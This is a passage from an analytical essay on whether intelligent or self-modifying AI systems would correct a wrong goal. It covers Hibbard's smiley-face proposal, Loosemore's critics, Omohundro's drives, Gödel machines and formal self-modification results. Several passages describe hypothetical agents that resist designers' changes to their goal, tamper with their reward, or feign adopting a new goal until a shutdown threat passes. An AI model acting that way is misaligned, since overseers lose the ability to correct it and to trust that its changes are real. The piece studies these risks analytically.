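In the ring, the sound part is the program, and in self-correction it is the voting routine and more than three-quarters of P's entries. Every part of von Neumann's machine can fail, but its wiring has to be right and its organs have to work nearly all the time. Gacs (1989) says in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* that a computer made entirely of unreliable components must do a great many things in parallel, because stored information decays wherever it is and needs constant upkeep. Research on serial computers,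 which take one step at a time, has to assume that some part of the device is free of faults. Blum, for instance, asked whether a Turing machine could compute reliably if faults affected its internal state but never its tape.

So the fourth premise, that a wrong construction contains nothing that leads to its own repair, is false of these systems. It becomes true once the damage reaches the part that does the repairing. A designer can add a way to repair that part too. The ring could keep a spare copy of its rules and reload them every night, which would let it survive the loss of machine 0's rule. But then the spare copy and the program that reloads it would have to stay sound. If the spare copy contained a mistake, the ring would reload the mistake every night.

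## The machine that mistakes smiling faces for happiness

Nothing in Dijkstra's ring represents the purpose of its rules. A machine far more intelligent than its designers, however, would know what they had wanted, and many people expect that this knowledge would lead it to notice and correct a mistake in its goal. Much of the argument concerns a 2001 proposal and the disaster that a critic thought it would cause.

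### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted future machines to love all humans. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected constraining them by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, and to value things like health and wealth. He warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, which a machine might raise by causing the deaths of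 unhappy people.

Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated in draft in 2006 and published in 2008. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face as a smiling person. If so, a superintelligence with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

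The difficulty is that the examples fit more than one rule. If every training photograph shows a living person, the rule "a curved mouth means happy" and the rule "a curved mouth on a living person means happy" agree on every photograph, and a million more of the same kind would not separate them. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky added that ruling out every tiny smiley would not fix the proposal, because the machine would then produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

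### So clever and so blind

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will also be able to build recognisers that read expressions better than humans do and will not mistake molecular smileys for human faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued more sharply that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. In a second email, he complained that the trivial failings of primitive systems don't show a general problem with reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward.

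Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, cited a well-known story about an army network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days. A network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, would have done the same. Its answer is foolish only compared with what the programmers intended. He also pointed out that the machine can't make molecular smileys at first, so nobody gets the chance to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, people's frowns will count for very little, because eight billion frowns among a trillion smileys are less than 1% of the expressions in view.

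Hibbard's contradiction goes away if we distinguish noticing that two things differ from classifying them differently. A superintelligence would see that a smiley differs from a human face. It would also see that a severely burned face differs from most other faces, yet that person's smile ought to count. In Hibbard's design, the hard-wired recogniser determines which differences matter. If the machine's superior understanding of happiness is only in its general knowledge, it won't affect what reinforces the machine.

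He had revised the design by 2004 so that the recogniser keeps learning, reinforced by agreement from whoever it currently recognises as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. That seems too harsh, since people who object to smileys now have a way to retrain the machine. But if the recogniser already counts nodding molecular figures as human, they can outvote everyone else, much as the program that multiplied by 4 won every vote among its own answers.

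Later work in machine learning supports Hibbard on one point, since learning a rich model of human faces turned out to be much easier than many people expected. It gives less support to freezing such a model and using it as a goal, because a recogniser that is excellent on ordinary pictures can fail badly on pictures that another system has found by searching for high scores.

Hibbard later found a different, serious mistake in his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine that valued people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still maintained that the smiley-face claim was an error, but he now called it moot.

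Better recognition might solve the problem of smileys but not the problem of modified people, because they really are satisfied and a perfect recogniser would report this correctly. So even if we accept Hibbard's point about cleverness, the objective is still defective. Hibbard himself, not a machine, discovered this defect eleven years after his column, and he credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He judged the objective by his own view of what would be good for people, and he would have found no error if he had thought it fine to alter them.

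### Loosemore's contradiction

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, sided with Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discussed the smileys and a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and that it is therefore odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposes the same thing.

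He thought that people who tell such stories have one design in mind, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores both its knowledge and its goals as explicit statements, and it tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The people telling these stories also assume, usually without saying so, what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, a machine can't consider that its reasoning may have led to an absurd conclusion. It may attach a probability to the conclusion, but it won't reconsider it even if its engineers protest.

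A superintelligent machine would know better. According to Loosemore, it would know that:

- many of its abstract terms have no clear application in the world
- new information can overturn what it now believes
- its probabilities contain unavoidable errors
- changes to its reasoning methods can have unexpected effects
- it has to cut its searches short, and the answer may depend on where it stops.

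He argued that no coherent system could tolerate the conflict between this knowledge and the doctrine. It would notice the conflict and redesign itself as what he called a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. It would also move the code that checks its plans with the programmers to the most secure place it could find. He concluded that even the worst design would therefore make itself safe. He added that no system of the logical kind had anything like human ability, while people were about seven billion examples of the swarm kind.

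He also argued that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence that the drip is a mistake has presumably ignored evidence on other occasions, and so could never have become superintelligent. In later discussion he gave the example of a robot gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen shouting. He thought it ludicrous that a superintelligence would go ahead.

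### Understanding without caring

Loosemore's critics had worked out their main answer by 2013, in response to an earlier statement of his view. They agree that a superintelligence would understand what its designers meant, perhaps better than the designers did. But this understanding is part of its knowledge of the world, and its goal determines how it uses that knowledge. A confidence trickster, for example, understands what his victim wants and uses that understanding to cheat him.

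The critics see several difficulties with the obvious remedy of programming the machine to do what we mean. The first version of the program, which they call the seed, is not yet intelligent, so its designers can't just tell it to understand them. Somebody has to write down in code what it is to grasp a speaker's meaning. That may be thousands of separate problems, and it may first require a good account of human values, since what people mean by a request depends on what they care about.

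Their central point is that the designers must write the seed before there is a superintelligence to advise them. The machine becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, and each version chooses the next by criteria inherited ultimately from the seed. Even if the designers included the instruction "when you are clever enough to understand human values, adopt them", the seed would need some test of what counts as human values and what counts as adopting them, and they would have to write that test with their own incomplete understanding. If the test is slightly off, the later machine may know this, and know that its designers would be horrified, but have no motive to correct it. If the designers do manage to write a seed that reliably comes to share their real intentions, they have solved the problem themselves, before the machine was clever enough to help.

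This applies the same conditional conclusion to a long series of programs. The critics add that a program trying to become more capable constantly gets corrections from the world, because bad plans fail, but that it gets no comparable signal when its values get worse.

Critics have objected that this reply shows only that an intelligent machine might keep a wrong goal, while its supporters use it to suggest that one probably will. That objection is fair. Critics have also said that the reply assumes a hand-written goal, which language models don't have. This objection is less damaging, because a goal learned in training can also differ from what a system knows its makers wanted.

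### Doubting a plan and doubting a goal

Loosemore's case depends on whether a machine that knows it can be wrong has a reason to doubt its goal as well as its plans. The flamethrower fails by the gardener's own goal because it produces charcoal instead of strawberries, so the gardener has every reason to reconsider the method. The drip succeeds by the machine's own goal, because the machine counts smiles and the drip produces them.

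Suppose a machine is comparing the drip with ordinary help, such as medicine and company. The drip would make eight billion people smile if it worked, but the machine gives it only a 90% chance of working because it knows that its own reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Ordinary help is certain to make five billion people smile and to produce smiles that the designers would accept as happiness. At first the machine thinks it 70% likely that the designers would also accept people on the drip as happy. Then the designers protest, and it lowers this to 1%. The table gives the expected score of each plan, in billions, for a machine that counts all smiles and for one that counts only those its designers would accept as happiness.

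| Plan | All smiles, before protest | All smiles, after protest | Accepted smiles, before protest | Accepted smiles, after protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drip | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.04 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary help | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The machine that counts all smiles can respond to evidence: it would switch to ordinary help if it came to think that the drip had less than a 62.5% chance of working. But the protest changes nothing, because the designers' opinion doesn't affect the score. Loosemore's prediction of a spontaneous repair requires a contradiction, and the machine has none, since "this plan will produce the most smiles" and "my designers did not want this" can both be true. It can also be unsure of both and still act.

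He is right about the machine that counts accepted smiles. The protest is evidence about the outcome that machine pursues, so the machine abandons the drip at once.

His description of logical AI covers both machines, since it includes goals written as sentences as well as a function that produces a number. If the goal is the sentence "make humans happy", and the machine has to use everything it knows to work out what that means, then choosing the drip results from a mistaken belief and all his remarks about fallibility apply. If the goal is whatever number a certain procedure returns, as it plainly is with Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser, there is nothing to misread. I suspect much of the disagreement arises because each side pictures a different one of these machines and thinks the choice too obvious to mention.

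The argument from the machine's history fails for the same reason. A young smile counter that misunderstood electricity would burn out its circuits and lose smiles, so it would learn about electricity. But it would lose no smiles by misunderstanding happiness, so it would have no reason to correct that mistake.

When commenters suggested that the doctrine was really about rigid goals, Loosemore denied it. He said he meant a machine that knows it is being rigid, knows how catastrophic the consequences will be, and carries on regardless. But the machine scores outcomes by counting smiles, so consequences that are catastrophic by its designers' standard get an excellent score. He also suggested that such a machine could go into a safe mode, but it could do so only if someone had built that mode and something to trigger it.

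Loosemore's predicted redesign is partly plausible. A smile counter might well replace a brittle reasoning engine with one that takes more context into account, because the new engine would make better plans. But it has no reason to make the new engine give its designers' objections more weight, and a formal result describes when agents preserve their goals in this way. In a swarm design, the drip would presumably conflict with many constraints, such as those about consent. But these constraints and their strengths also need a source, and as one commenter observed, Loosemore's seven billion examples include some people who kill.

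### Checking code

Loosemore also made a more promising suggestion, which does not depend on a contradiction. Replying to Yudkowsky's point about ghosts in the machine, he wrote that no ghost is necessary, because another part of the program could compare the motivation code with what the programmers say they intended. This is correct, and the shop till with its nightly check works on the same principle.

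In his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky even called a check of this kind an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine that has to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code may do better by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before it acts should have asked them before rewiring their brains.

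Yudkowsky's difficulty arises if the check gives the machine the goal of increasing approval, but not in the same way if the programmers must approve every plan before the machine carries it out. Rewiring their brains is itself a plan, so the machine would need their approval first. Builders can choose to require prior approval and rank efficiency below that requirement.

But somebody still has to program the gate, and could get it wrong in several ways. If the gate covers only physical actions, the machine may be able to persuade its programmers without first asking permission. If it accepts any "yes", the programmers might approve the drip because the machine described it as "a course of medication that ends unhappiness". One critic raised this with Loosemore as a problem of translation: the machine's concepts may not match ours, and its account of a plan may leave out what we would most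 want to know. Loosemore answered that the machine would ask whether a plan gives people a choice or forces them, and would consult a sample of people if the plan used force. It would treat psychological manipulation as force, because manipulation has so much in common with deception and harm. That would work well in a machine whose concepts resemble ours, but the critic was asking how to get such a machine.

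So adding code to check the goal program moves the problem to the checking code, but it can still be worth doing. Suppose one goal program in ten is wrong and the check misses one wrong goal in ten. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only one project in a hundred ends up with an undetected wrong goal. If the same people wrote both programs and all equate happiness with smiling, the check will miss far more, and the figure may stay close to one in ten.

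It also matters where the check gets its standard. If the programmers supply it each time, the repair is partly an external correction, and it will stop working if they become unavailable or change their minds for bad reasons. If the standard is a stored statement of their intentions, the repair is internal, but it can be no better than the statement. If the statement were "everyone should be smiling", for example, a perfectly sound check would approve the drip and might reject a better goal. One commenter has cited Constitutional AI, in which a language model is trained partly through its own reading of written principles, as an existing example of checking code.

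### People change their values

An argument that intelligent machines are stuck with their first goals seems to apply equally to people. Genes and upbringing form people without their consent, but they still give up cruel beliefs, leave or join religions, and regret what they used to want. If fixed causes don't prevent this in us, they shouldn't prevent it in a machine.

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, have a general version of this objection. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an essay by Eli, summarises their view before disputing it. They hold that a general intelligence is creative, meaning it can produce and criticise ideas of any kind, and that its goals are ideas like any others. Evolution gave people a fear of heights, but some learn to find skydiving exhilarating. A machine would likewise start with tendencies from its design and could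 overcome them. In their view, attempts to fix its values would either cripple its creativity or enslave it, so we should raise it kindly and reason with it, as we do with children. They accept that a powerful machine might get stuck on a bad idea for a time and do a lot of damage.

Eli agrees with much of this. He expects machines to change their goals, and he would not want to lock in his own present values, which he assumes are flawed. He disagrees about how criticism works. A student having second thoughts about becoming a doctor might consider the pay, the lives he would save or what his parents would think. Each of these sways him only because he already cares about it. If someone told him to paint things orange instead, because the world would then contain more orange, he would see that the argument was valid and ignore it. He can also question his interest in money, but only by appealing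 to something else he values. The questioning either ends in goals he holds for no further reason or goes in a circle. Either way, Eli argues, one can trace an agent's present goals back to the ones it started with.

This account fits human self-correction fairly well. According to Eli, evolution has given most people tribal instincts, but also empathy and a sense of fairness. Someone who grew up despising foreigners can lose his contempt because it conflicts with his empathy and sense of fairness. This correction comes from within him and changes what he wants as well as how he pursues it. People are therefore a counterexample to the claim that no agent with a fixed construction can revise a bad value.

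It doesn't show that every agent can. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips can consider any other goal, but it will evaluate each one by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips. A critical rationalist may answer that no general intelligence could be so narrow-minded. Eli replies that critical rationalists believe in universal computation, so they must accept that such a mind is possible, since a computer could run it. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it gives little reason to expect engineers to build one. A system that learns from human writing may acquire a mixture of concerns more like the student's.

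Eli's evidence that people keep their goals when offered a change is weaker than his logic. Based on worksheets from his workshops, he says that people with a low sex drive would refuse a pill to raise it and people with a high one would refuse a pill to lower it. But the question on the worksheets was whether people would rather make everyone in the world asexual or everyone bisexual. He also thinks that many sociopaths would refuse a cure, which he admits is speculation.

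### Petersen's coherent paperclip maker

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) thinks in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to decency, because its goal is less definite than it looks. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

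But learning requires a standard, which leads to what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason reveals a deeper goal, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

People seem to avoid this problem. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his basic values have changed and he is better for it. Even if he always wanted happiness and has merely found a better way to get it, happiness is such a vague goal that filling in the details is hardly different from choosing a new one. Petersen suggests that we fill them in by making our aims and beliefs support one another as far as possible. He thinks this coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

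He then argues that seeking coherence leads an agent to take other people's goals into account. A coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, and then has to think about hiring thugs to drag her there, because she will mind very much on the day. For a program that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so its plans must account for all its successors. The machine is also a successor of its designers, so it should interpret its goal in light of theirs and conclude that they wanted clips that hold paper. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, so the machine ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals,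 which Petersen regards as very close to ethical reasoning, if not the same thing.

The step from successors back to designers is the weakest. An agent has a reason to pass its goal on, because its successors will then work for that goal. It gains nothing comparable by taking on the goals of whoever came before it. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and people who understand this still use contraception. Coherence alone also allows too many goals. A goal that includes staples can be as coherent as one that leaves them out, and Petersen repeats another philosopher's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering, seems possible.

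He doesn't claim much for the argument as a whole, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to start a superintelligence, the machine would have nothing to work out and we would be in serious trouble.

Hibbard's original design seems to be another exception, and its goal is not simple. Engineers train a recogniser on examples and then freeze it, so nobody has to write the goal out and the machine never has to reason about it. Petersen's machine starts to think about what its designers wanted when it meets a case its goal doesn't cover. A frozen recogniser has no such cases, because it returns a number for any input, including a molecular smiley.

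## The agent that may rewrite its own goal

Hibbard's engineers hard-wire the recogniser, but a machine that can edit its own program could replace it with a better one. Self-modification, in which a system changes its own program, weights or goal, therefore seems to offer a means of repair that the earlier machines lacked. The homeostat could not change its own limits, whereas a machine with access to all of its code could change any part of it. Whether it would make such changes depends on how it determines that one version of itself is better than another.

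### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such a machine would usually leave its goal alone. He described several "drives", tendencies that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the utility function from change.

A change to a system's program affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm keeps bringing benefits, but a changed goal keeps the system working for something else, which is very bad by its current goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, describes an imagined agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) is built to win as many games as possible. It resists even the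 mild change of playing checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

An agent's power to rewrite itself may even entrench its goal. Omohundro pointed out that builders may leave a goal buried in a complicated algorithm. A system that expects its later versions to modify themselves has a reason to make the goal explicit, so that those versions will pursue it. He also doubted that anyone could prevent self-modification by locking the source code, because the system could build a second program to do the forbidden computation.

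### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland and Munich, had already designed a program with nearly unlimited freedom to rewrite itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, because it contains a full description of itself. It works like this:

1. The starting program has a part that deals with the environment, perhaps rather badly, and a part that searches for proofs.
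2. The program also contains axioms. They describe the hardware, the starting program, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function u.
3. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worth making.
4. A successful proof establishes that u is higher if the machine runs the rewrite now than if it leaves the program as it is and keeps searching.
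5. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

"Keeps searching" covers every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine does not accept the first small improvement and miss a large one. The proof must also account for later rewrites that the present one makes possible. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is the best available, given u and provided that the axioms are consistent. The hardware's rule F stays fixed throughout, so Ashby's proof still applies to the machine even if all of its original software is replaced.

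A Gödel machine is very good at removing defects in its own methods. It can change how it divides its time between acting and searching, run experiments to learn about its surroundings, or spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. Marcus Hutter had earlier designed general problem solvers with fixed proof searchers. Schmidhuber said these would always run slower than necessary, by factors typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can remove such a delay if it can prove that doing so is useful.

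Suppose the van's navigation unit were a Gödel machine with "least time" as its utility function. If its axioms let it learn about traffic from its journeys, it could prove that a planner based on recorded times would get the van home sooner, and it would install that planner. It could also consider a new goal that keeps the van away from the school. But the longer route scores worse by "least time", so the comparison in step 4 favours keeping the old goal, and if the axioms are true, the searcher cannot prove otherwise. Schmidhuber stated that the machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

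He also considered a weaker test, which requires only that a rewrite be provably no worse. The navigation unit could then adopt the goal "least time, and when two routes are equally fast, avoid the school". But it could just as well adopt the goal of passing the school in such cases, because "least time" ranks equally fast routes the same.

Schmidhuber expected the machine to replace or extend its axioms with theorems derived from them, which may speed up its reasoning but won't remove a false axiom. If an axiom misdescribes the hardware, the machine may validly prove from it that a harmful rewrite is useful. An observation that contradicts an axiom is worse, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber noted that axioms stated as probabilities partly avoid this, because an unlikely event does not contradict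 them.

### What it cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore pass over improvements that would help but that it can't prove helpful. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, and wrote that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, humans cannot do much either. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since people often adopt a change because it worked in trials. The self-modifying programs that people have actually run rely on tests in much the same way.

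Time is a more practical limit. The starting searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is twenty instructions long, its share is one part in 10²⁰. For every step this program needs, the whole search may take about 10²⁰ steps, or about three thousand years at a billion steps a second. The machine can speed up its own search, but it first has to find a proof that the change is worthwhile. Some of these proofs may be short. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install, without calculating the exact value of making the change or of leaving the subroutine alone.

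These limits do not explain why the machine keeps a wrong goal. An unlimited prover with the goal "least time" would still send the van past the school, and it would find the quickest street sooner than a limited one.

### Three ways to value the future

Omohundro's informal argument assumes that the agent judges a new goal by its old one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens with and without that assumption. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be any utility function. The utility functions score only what happens in the world, so the agent gets no reward or penalty for the switch itself. Each step scores between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a constant less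 than 1.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. Everitt and colleagues defined three kinds of agent, which differ in how they forecast and score the future:

| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy assumed to act in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal the agent will have by then | Present or new, with the same result |
| Ignorant | The present goal | The present policy |
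| Realistic | The present goal | The policy that the change will install |

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the number 1, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent types the command. If γ is 0.9, the new goal gives it 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, and playing chess well cannot earn it more. Afterwards it may care only about preventing anyone from changing the goal back, or it may not even care whether someone switches it off.

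An ignorant agent has no preference about typing the command, because it assumes that it will go on playing as it does now whether or not it types it. It may therefore type the command by accident. A Mars rover also modifies itself in this sense if it runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover does not predict how the damage would affect its later decisions.

A realistic agent doesn't type the command, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win. The proof generalizes this reasoning. If a new policy would do worse by the present goal after some observation the agent considers possible, installing it has a lower expected score than keeping the old one. An agent that always picks the highest expected score therefore won't install it. Any policy it does install is equally good by the original goal and faces the same choice at the next step, so the argument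 applies at every later step too. Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one best policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues later showed that every best policy makes only changes that are harmless by the original goal, even when it breaks ties arbitrarily.

To preserve its goal, then, the agent must foresee how a change will affect its later behaviour and judge the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues call self-modification harmless under these conditions, but they assume that the initial utility function matches what the designers want. If it doesn't, they write, the agent will resist the designers' attempts to change the function. The proof doesn't depend on the goal being right, so an agent that meets both conditions will also preserve a wrong goal.

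A realistic agent may also remove one of the ways it could have repaired its methods. If it is wrong about its environment, it may need to try actions that look unpromising to discover the mistake. Those experiments usually lower its expected score, so it may rewrite itself to stop making them.

The theorem covers changes to the goal but not to the information that goes into it. If the chess agent's goal is to receive rewards, it may keep that goal and tamper with the chess program so that the program rewards losing. Omohundro compared a robot whose goal is to increase its win counter with a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. A robot whose goal is to win games would gain nothing by changing the counter.

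### Winning games or teaching pupils

Suppose a school buys a robot to teach children chess, but its makers have given it the goal u, the number of games it wins. The intended goal, v, is the number of children who learn to play. If the robot keeps u, it wins 1,000 games against beginners and teaches nobody. If it adopts v, it teaches 100 children and wins 10 games. It could also adopt a third goal, w, which gives every outcome a million points, and it would then sit idle.

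| Choice | Games won (u) | Children taught (v) | Realistic score | Ignorant score | Hedonistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adopt v | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Adopt w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The realistic robot keeps u because 1,000 games are more than 10, even though it may know that the school wanted a teacher. The intelligence that Hibbard and Loosemore counted on would let it fill in the table more accurately, but the first row would still have the highest realistic score.

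The hedonistic robot, which judges by its future goal, also keeps u if it can choose only between u and v, because it will score 1,000 by u and only 100 by v. These numbers measure different things. If the makers had written v to count lessons instead of children, at twenty lessons a child, adopting v would score 2,000 and the robot would switch. Adopting v would give the school the same teaching under either count, so the robot would switch to the right goal only because the units had changed.

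The rule can also replace a correct goal with a wrong one. A hedonistic robot built with v, counted in children, would exchange it for u at the first opportunity, because 1,000 is more than 100. Once w is available, the robot chooses w whatever goal it started with. Judging by the future goal favours goals that are easy to score highly on, and the easiest is one that every outcome satisfies.

### When a realistic agent does change its goal

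A realistic robot would adopt v if that won it more games. Suppose the school threatens to switch it off unless it becomes a teacher. The robot would then win no games if it kept u, but 10 if it adopted v. Omohundro gave several similar examples. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a criminal one might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid being locked up.

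The robot would do better still by pretending to adopt v until the danger had passed, so the school needs some way to read the robot's program and check that the change is real. If the school can do that, the threat works and the defect goes away. But this is external correction, because the school knows what v is and controls the switch. A school that wrongly believed chess lessons should consist of memorising openings could use the same threat to install that goal.

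Omohundro's other exceptions are stranger. If a long utility function takes up memory needed for other things, the system may delete parts it never expects to use. It might also adopt a goal of taking revenge on anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and let others see the change so that they leave it alone. Omohundro credited this possibility to Carl Shulman. He also imagined a utility function that rewards the system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. In each case, the system judges the change by its present goal. A goal of revenge helps the robot win games but brings it no closer to teaching anyone.

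### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent always picks the action with the highest expected score, so one might hope that a little irrationality would weaken a wrong goal's hold on the agent. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) adapted the model of Everitt and colleagues by replacing perfect choice with an agent that may choose a plan whose expected score is up to ε below the best. They also assumed that no human operator corrects the agent.

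They found that a small error at the start can permit a very large one later. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the most an agent can score is 10, and the permitted error ε is 0.01. Judged by the agent's original goal, its possible loss from step 23 onwards is about 0.1. From step 45 it is about 1, and from step 67 it is the full 10. Because later rewards are discounted, a successor that is worthless from step 67 onwards lowers the score measured from the start by less than 0.01. The agent may therefore install that successor and stay within its permitted error. If γ is 0.99, it takes about 900 steps for the possible loss to become total.

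Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case. But it shows that an agent that is merely close to rational isn't guaranteed to preserve its goal. Such an agent might know that it makes mistakes, as Loosemore thought a superintelligence would. Tětek and colleagues observe that this knowledge would not necessarily help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its mistakes is subject to the same error.

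If an agent chooses perfectly but its goal misjudges each step by at most 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, measured by the correct goal. Self-modification doesn't raise this limit, however long the agent runs, but the agent keeps its slightly wrong goal. The result is reassuring only if the error is small, since an agent whose goal misjudges each step by 0.5 could lose all 10.

So an imperfect agent can lose a wrong goal, and it could in principle arrive at the right one by chance. But the theorem limits only the size of the agent's errors, as measured by its own goal, and nothing in the model steers those errors towards what the designers intended. For example, a goal might consist of twenty yes-or-no settings, one of them wrong, with each mistake flipping one setting at random. The first mistake has one chance in twenty of correcting the goal and nineteen of adding a second error.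 If it does correct the goal, the next mistake will make it wrong again. Over a long run, all twenty settings are right only about one-millionth of the time. As with a program that rewrites itself at random, a lasting repair would need a mechanism that detects the right setting and keeps it.

### Systems without a fixed goal

All these results concern agents with a utility function, and real systems may have none. In the online discussion *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, one contributor argues that learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends heavily on the situation and changes as the systems encounter new situations. The contributor expects AI systems trained in complex environments to be morally uncertain by default, but thinks it less likely that people could persuade a system much cleverer than they are by talking to it.

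The theorem applies only to an agent that forecasts its future and compares the results by a goal. A defender of goal preservation could answer that a utility function can be found for every agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is the best possible by a utility function that gives the highest score for doing whatever the policy does. But such a function only describes behaviour. A washing machine maximises one perfectly, and it won't resist a mechanic who changes its program.

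Omohundro's better answer was that a system without a consistent goal has reasons to acquire one. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up its fuel, and others can take its money by offering it one trade after another. A system that examines its own program would try to remove such weaknesses. He thought it would end up behaving like an agent with a single utility function, which it would then protect.

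This is plausible for a system that loses something by being inconsistent and can notice this, but it doesn't settle which goal the system will end up with. The traveller can break the circle by giving up any one of its three preferences. If it gives up preferring Chicago to Memphis, its favourite city is Memphis. If it gives up preferring Memphis to New York, its favourite is New York, and if it gives up preferring New York to Chicago, its favourite is Chicago. All three repairs make it consistent, so consistency is no reason to choose one over another.

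The objection weakens the case against self-correction, because a system with several goals may already have the right one among them. A chess robot with both winning and teaching as goals would have to weigh them against each other. With the figures above, it would teach if one child counted for more than 9.9 games, and otherwise keep beating beginners. It might therefore do what the school intended without being corrected, but only if its construction or training had already given teaching enough weight.

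## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Programmers have built and run self-modifying programs much cruder than a Gödel machine. These programs try a change, measure the result and keep the change if it scores well, without the proof Schmidhuber requires. What such a program can repair depends on where the score comes from and whether the program can interfere with it.

### Rules that change rules

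Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program he developed at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. His earlier program, AM, used heuristics to explore mathematics but eventually got stuck because it could not invent new ones. Lenat therefore let Eurisko's heuristics operate on other heuristics as well as on numbers or ship designs.

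Eurisko stored every concept, including every heuristic, as a record with named slots. Some slots held a worth score between 0 and 1000. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game about spaceships, had two worth scores, both initially 500. Its worth as a weapon fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it. Its worth as a record fell to 400 because the program had spent time comparing it with other weapons and learned little. Another slot named the concept's creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, this was always Lenat at first, but as the program ran, more and more slots named the heuristic that had produced the concept.

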